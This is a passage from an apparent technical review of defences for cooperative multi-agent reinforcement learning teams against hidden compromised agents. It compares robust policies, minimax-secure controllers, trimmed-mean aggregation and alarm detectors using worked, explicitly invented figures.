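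One baseline was the same method without beliefs, so comparing the two is the best test of whether suspicion helps. In one of the baseline's StarCraft battles, the compromised marine advanced, and two teammates at half health apparently took this for help and withdrew. The enemy then killed a weaker marine they had left exposed. Marines with beliefs concentrated their fire and shielded damaged teammates.

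Li and colleagues report that unattacked performance was on par with MAPPO, the ordinary algorithm they built on. This is encouraging, but the setup made it easier to achieve. During training, they saved versions that had become more robust without losing unattacked reward. The unattacked team also had four marines against three, so its policy could get somewhat worse without the team losing battles.

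### Planning for the worst change to the plan

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) does not even use a belief about which agents are compromised. In its model, a central controller announces an action for every agent. A fixed, hidden group of agents sees all the announced actions and can replace those of its own members. The controller observes the next state and the reward, but not the actions the agents actually took.

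Suppose the controller of the three hunters has two plans, with these invented returns:

| Plan | Every hunter obeys | Worst change by the compromised hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Surround the prey in the open | 10 | 2 |
| Drive the prey into a corner | 7 | 6 |

An ordinary controller would surround the prey. A secure one would choose the corner, because it guarantees 6 instead of 2, and would give up 3 points whenever the attacker does nothing. Over several steps, the secure value of a state is

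V(s) = max over plans a of min over changes u of E[ R + V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The controller needs to learn how badly each plan can turn out, but not which hunter would be responsible.

If the attacker must choose its change before seeing the plan, the controller may need to randomise. In the game where two agents have to match, an attacker that sees the plan can always make it fail, but a random plan succeeds half the time against an attacker that can't see it.

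The controller's shortfall in an episode is the best return that any policy could guarantee, minus the return that its own policy guarantees. Sun and Wang split this into two parts:

shortfall = (best guarantee − actual expected return) + (actual expected return − own guarantee).

If the controller surrounds the prey and the attacker does nothing, the shortfall is 6 − 2 = 4, which splits into (6 − 10) + (10 − 2). The controller earns 10, more than the best guarantee of 6, but its plan is unsafe because it guarantees only 2.

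Sun and Wang prove that their learner keeps the total of the first part over K episodes to about H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithms, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint plans. The average per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as K grows. If no agent is compromised, there is nothing to overwrite and the best guarantee is the ordinary optimum, so the learner's caution should not reduce its performance in the long run.

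No learner can control the second part. Suppose two plans both earn 1 while the attacker behaves, but the attacker could reduce one of them to 0. If it behaves in every episode, the controller's observations never show which plan is vulnerable. Over 1,000 episodes, any learner will have an expected shortfall of at least 500 in one of the two cases. This holds even if the controller knows which agent is compromised, because the agent's identity doesn't reveal what harm it could do. Knowing the identity would help an operator who could remove the agent, but the model doesn't allow that.

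The guarantee is also far from practical use. For 25 steps, 100 states and three hunters with five actions each, the full formula gives a lower limit on losses than the trivial one (losing everything in every episode) only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Such constants are usually pessimistic. However, the learner also has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in each episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that it can do this efficiently.

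### When the team is still learning

Most of the detectors in earlier sections work only on teams whose policies have stopped changing. Agents that are still learning, and that train by sharing what they have learned, can protect themselves by discounting reports that differ greatly from the rest.

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each receive their own reward and try to estimate the average future reward of all honest agents under a fixed policy. The agents repeatedly send one another the parameters of their estimates. A compromised agent acts normally but can send false parameters, including different ones to different neighbours.

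Hairi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find the honest agents' average reward. Suppose four agents receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at every step, and one of them is compromised but follows the algorithm perfectly. The honest average is 3 if the compromised agent is the one with reward 1, and 2 if it is the one with reward 4. The two middle agents observe the same thing in both cases, so they can't find the correct average in both. A detector wouldn't help, because the compromised agent has done nothing unusual.

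An algorithm could instead aim for a weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. Suppose four agents have rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and one of them may be compromised. If it is the fourth, the answer must lie between 1 and 2, and if it is the first, the answer must lie between 2 and 4. The two middle agents can't tell which case they are in, so the only safe answer is 2. If the fourth agent is the compromised one, that answer gives the honest first agent no weight. In general, if there are h honest agents and up to f agents may be compromised, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f of the honest agents get any weight.

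Hairi and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses a trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest reports and averages the rest. If three honest agents report 1, 2 and 3 and a compromised agent reports 100, the plain average is 26.5, while the trimmed mean with f = 1 is 2.5. The trimmed mean stays between 1.5 and 2.5 whatever the compromised agent reports.

They tested it in Simple Spread with ten agents, two of them malicious. The agents moved at random while learning to estimate rewards. The trimmed mean did best overall against three attacks. Even under a strong attack designed to shift the combined estimate, its error was comparable to that of plain averaging without attackers. Another method, Krum, has each agent adopt the report closest to a group of the others. Agents using Krum agreed closely, but on values that were badly wrong, so agreement among agents is weak evidence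 that they have resisted an attack. The proof that honest agents come to agree covers only estimates with one parameter, whereas the test used 40. It also doesn't show that the value they agree on converges.

Trimming has a stronger guarantee when honest agents are all estimating the same thing. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among the same options with unknown average rewards and pool their results. The paper's bound on each agent's losses contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the largest share of an agent's neighbours that may be compromised. The factor is 1.7 at 20%, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. Pooling data among ten agents divides the bound's main term by about ten, so allowing for 40% compromised neighbours removes much of the benefit. The agents must also know α in advance.

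Cooperative teams usually share one reward, so they resemble the agents in Hu and colleagues' paper more than those in Hairi and colleagues'. But neither paper covers an agent whose harmful actions change what its teammates experience. If a hijacked hunter keeps letting the prey escape, trimming can't correct for it, because the honest hunters' reports will agree with each other and accurately describe a game that the attacker has altered.

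### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that one episode in 1,000 is attacked and that a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 clean episodes. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. The share depends heavily on how common attacks are:

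| Attacked episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If the attacker stays in control of the agent, waiting for a second alarm makes it much easier to tell a real attack from a false alarm. At one attack in 1,000, a second alarm in the next episode raises the probability of a real attack from 9% to 90%, if false alarms in different episodes are independent. But the team then has to play another episode with the attacker.

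Several observers can provide a second opinion within the same episode. If four independent observers monitor a teammate and any of them can raise the alarm, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Requiring more votes has the opposite effect. With each observer as good as the detector above, and one attack in 1,000 episodes, the results are these:

| Votes needed out of four | Attacks caught | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
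|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.06% | 63% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 0.0004% | 99.6% |

These figures are too optimistic for a real team, because observers of the same teammate don't make independent mistakes. An uncompromised hunter that swerves around an obstacle only it can see will look suspicious to all of them at once. If the observers always made the same mistakes, voting would leave the false positive rate at 1%. Voting also misses attacks that only one teammate can notice.

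Requiring more votes also makes it harder for a compromised observer to get an honest teammate excluded. Under the two-vote rule, the compromised observer needs one mistaken vote from the other three observers, which happens in about 3% of episodes. If three votes are required, it needs two mistaken votes, which happens in 0.03% of episodes.

### Which defence earns more

The choice between the two defences depends on the return each achieves with and without an attack. The following returns are invented. Detect-and-exclude runs an ordinary policy and removes any agent its detector flags.

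| Defence | No attack | Attack caught | Attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 92 | 70 | 70 |
| Detect-and-exclude | 99 | 65 | 30 |

If the detector catches 90% of attacks, detect-and-exclude earns an average of 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 30 = 61.5 under attack, which is 8.5 less than the robust policy. Without an attack, it earns 7 more. If a share p of episodes is attacked, the two earn the same on average when 7(1 − p) = 8.5p, or p ≈ 45%. Detect-and-exclude earns more when attacks are rarer than that. If the detector catches only 20% of attacks, detect-and-exclude earns 37 under attack, and the break-even point falls to 17.5%.

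Attacks on most systems are presumably much rarer than either figure, which favours detection. But if fewer than 3% of episodes are attacked, a team with no defence at all, earning 100 normally and 30 under attack, does better on average than the 90% detector. The case for any defence against rare attacks therefore depends on avoiding the worst outcomes. If a return of 30 means that a drone has crashed into a crowd, an operator may willingly give up 7 points in every episode to rule that out.

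The score of 99 already includes losses from false alarms. If removing a healthy agent also leaves the team with 65, each false alarm lowers the score by 35 points, so the one-point gap from an undefended team corresponds to false alarms in about 3% of clean episodes. If the false alarm rate were above 23%, detect-and-exclude would score lower than the robust policy even when there is no attack.

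The 7 points that the robust policy loses when there is no attack and the return after a missed attack matter more than the other invented figures. If the parity that Li and colleagues report holds more widely, the 7-point loss largely disappears, and so does most of the argument for relying on detection alone. The return after a missed attack would be higher in tasks like the StarCraft battles of Kazari and colleagues (2023), where attackers could hide only by limiting the harm they did. It would stay low in tasks like their foraging game, where an attacker could do full damage and still mostly escape detection. If missed attacks leave a return of 80 instead of 30, even the 20% detector averages 77 under attack and beats the robust policy at every attack rate.

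### The value of repair

The comparison so far treats each episode separately, which understates the value of detection. An attacker who controls a hunter in one episode will probably still control it in the next, and the operator of a robust team won't learn why it keeps earning 70. Suppose an attack lasts 20 episodes unless the operator detects the compromised agent and replaces it with a healthy spare. The robust policy averages 70, while a team with a detector that catches the attack in 90% of the episodes in which it is active averages 97.

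Even the 20% detector leads to an average of 84, and its total passes the robust policy's by the tenth episode. These figures assume that the detector gets a new chance to catch the attacker in each episode, but it would never catch one who had found a permanent blind spot. They also assume that the repair works, but cutting off suspect traffic signals sometimes made traffic worse.

Robustness is more useful than detection when there is no spare agent to replace a compromised one, or when the harm is done before anyone can respond. A robust policy needs no alarm threshold and starts limiting the damage at the first step. Belief-based robust policies respond more slowly because they need some evidence of an attack first, but they don't have to wait for an operator.

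### Using both

A team can combine detection with robust training by letting the strength of the evidence decide the response. On the invented figures, keeping a suspect and playing normally earns 99 if it is healthy and 30 if it is compromised. Excluding it earns 65 either way, so exclusion is better only if the probability that the suspect is compromised exceeds about 49%. When one episode in 1,000 is attacked, a single alarm raises that probability to only 9%, so the operator should keep the agent. A second alarm raises it to 90%, and the operator should then remove the agent.

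Switching the whole team to the robust policy is a useful intermediate step. If we ignore any losses before the switch, it beats normal play once the probability passes 15%, and it beats excluding the suspect for the rest of that episode at any probability. The operator can then replace the suspect between episodes, when a mistake does less harm.

The method of Li and colleagues combines detection and robustness in a single policy, and it outperforms the version without beliefs, which is evidence that the combination helps. But it would need adjusting for a deployed team that is rarely attacked. Half of the training episodes contained an attacker, so when a well-calibrated network gives a 90% probability of an attack, its observations have multiplied the odds by nine. If only one episode in 1,000 is attacked, the same observations justify a probability of about 0.9%.
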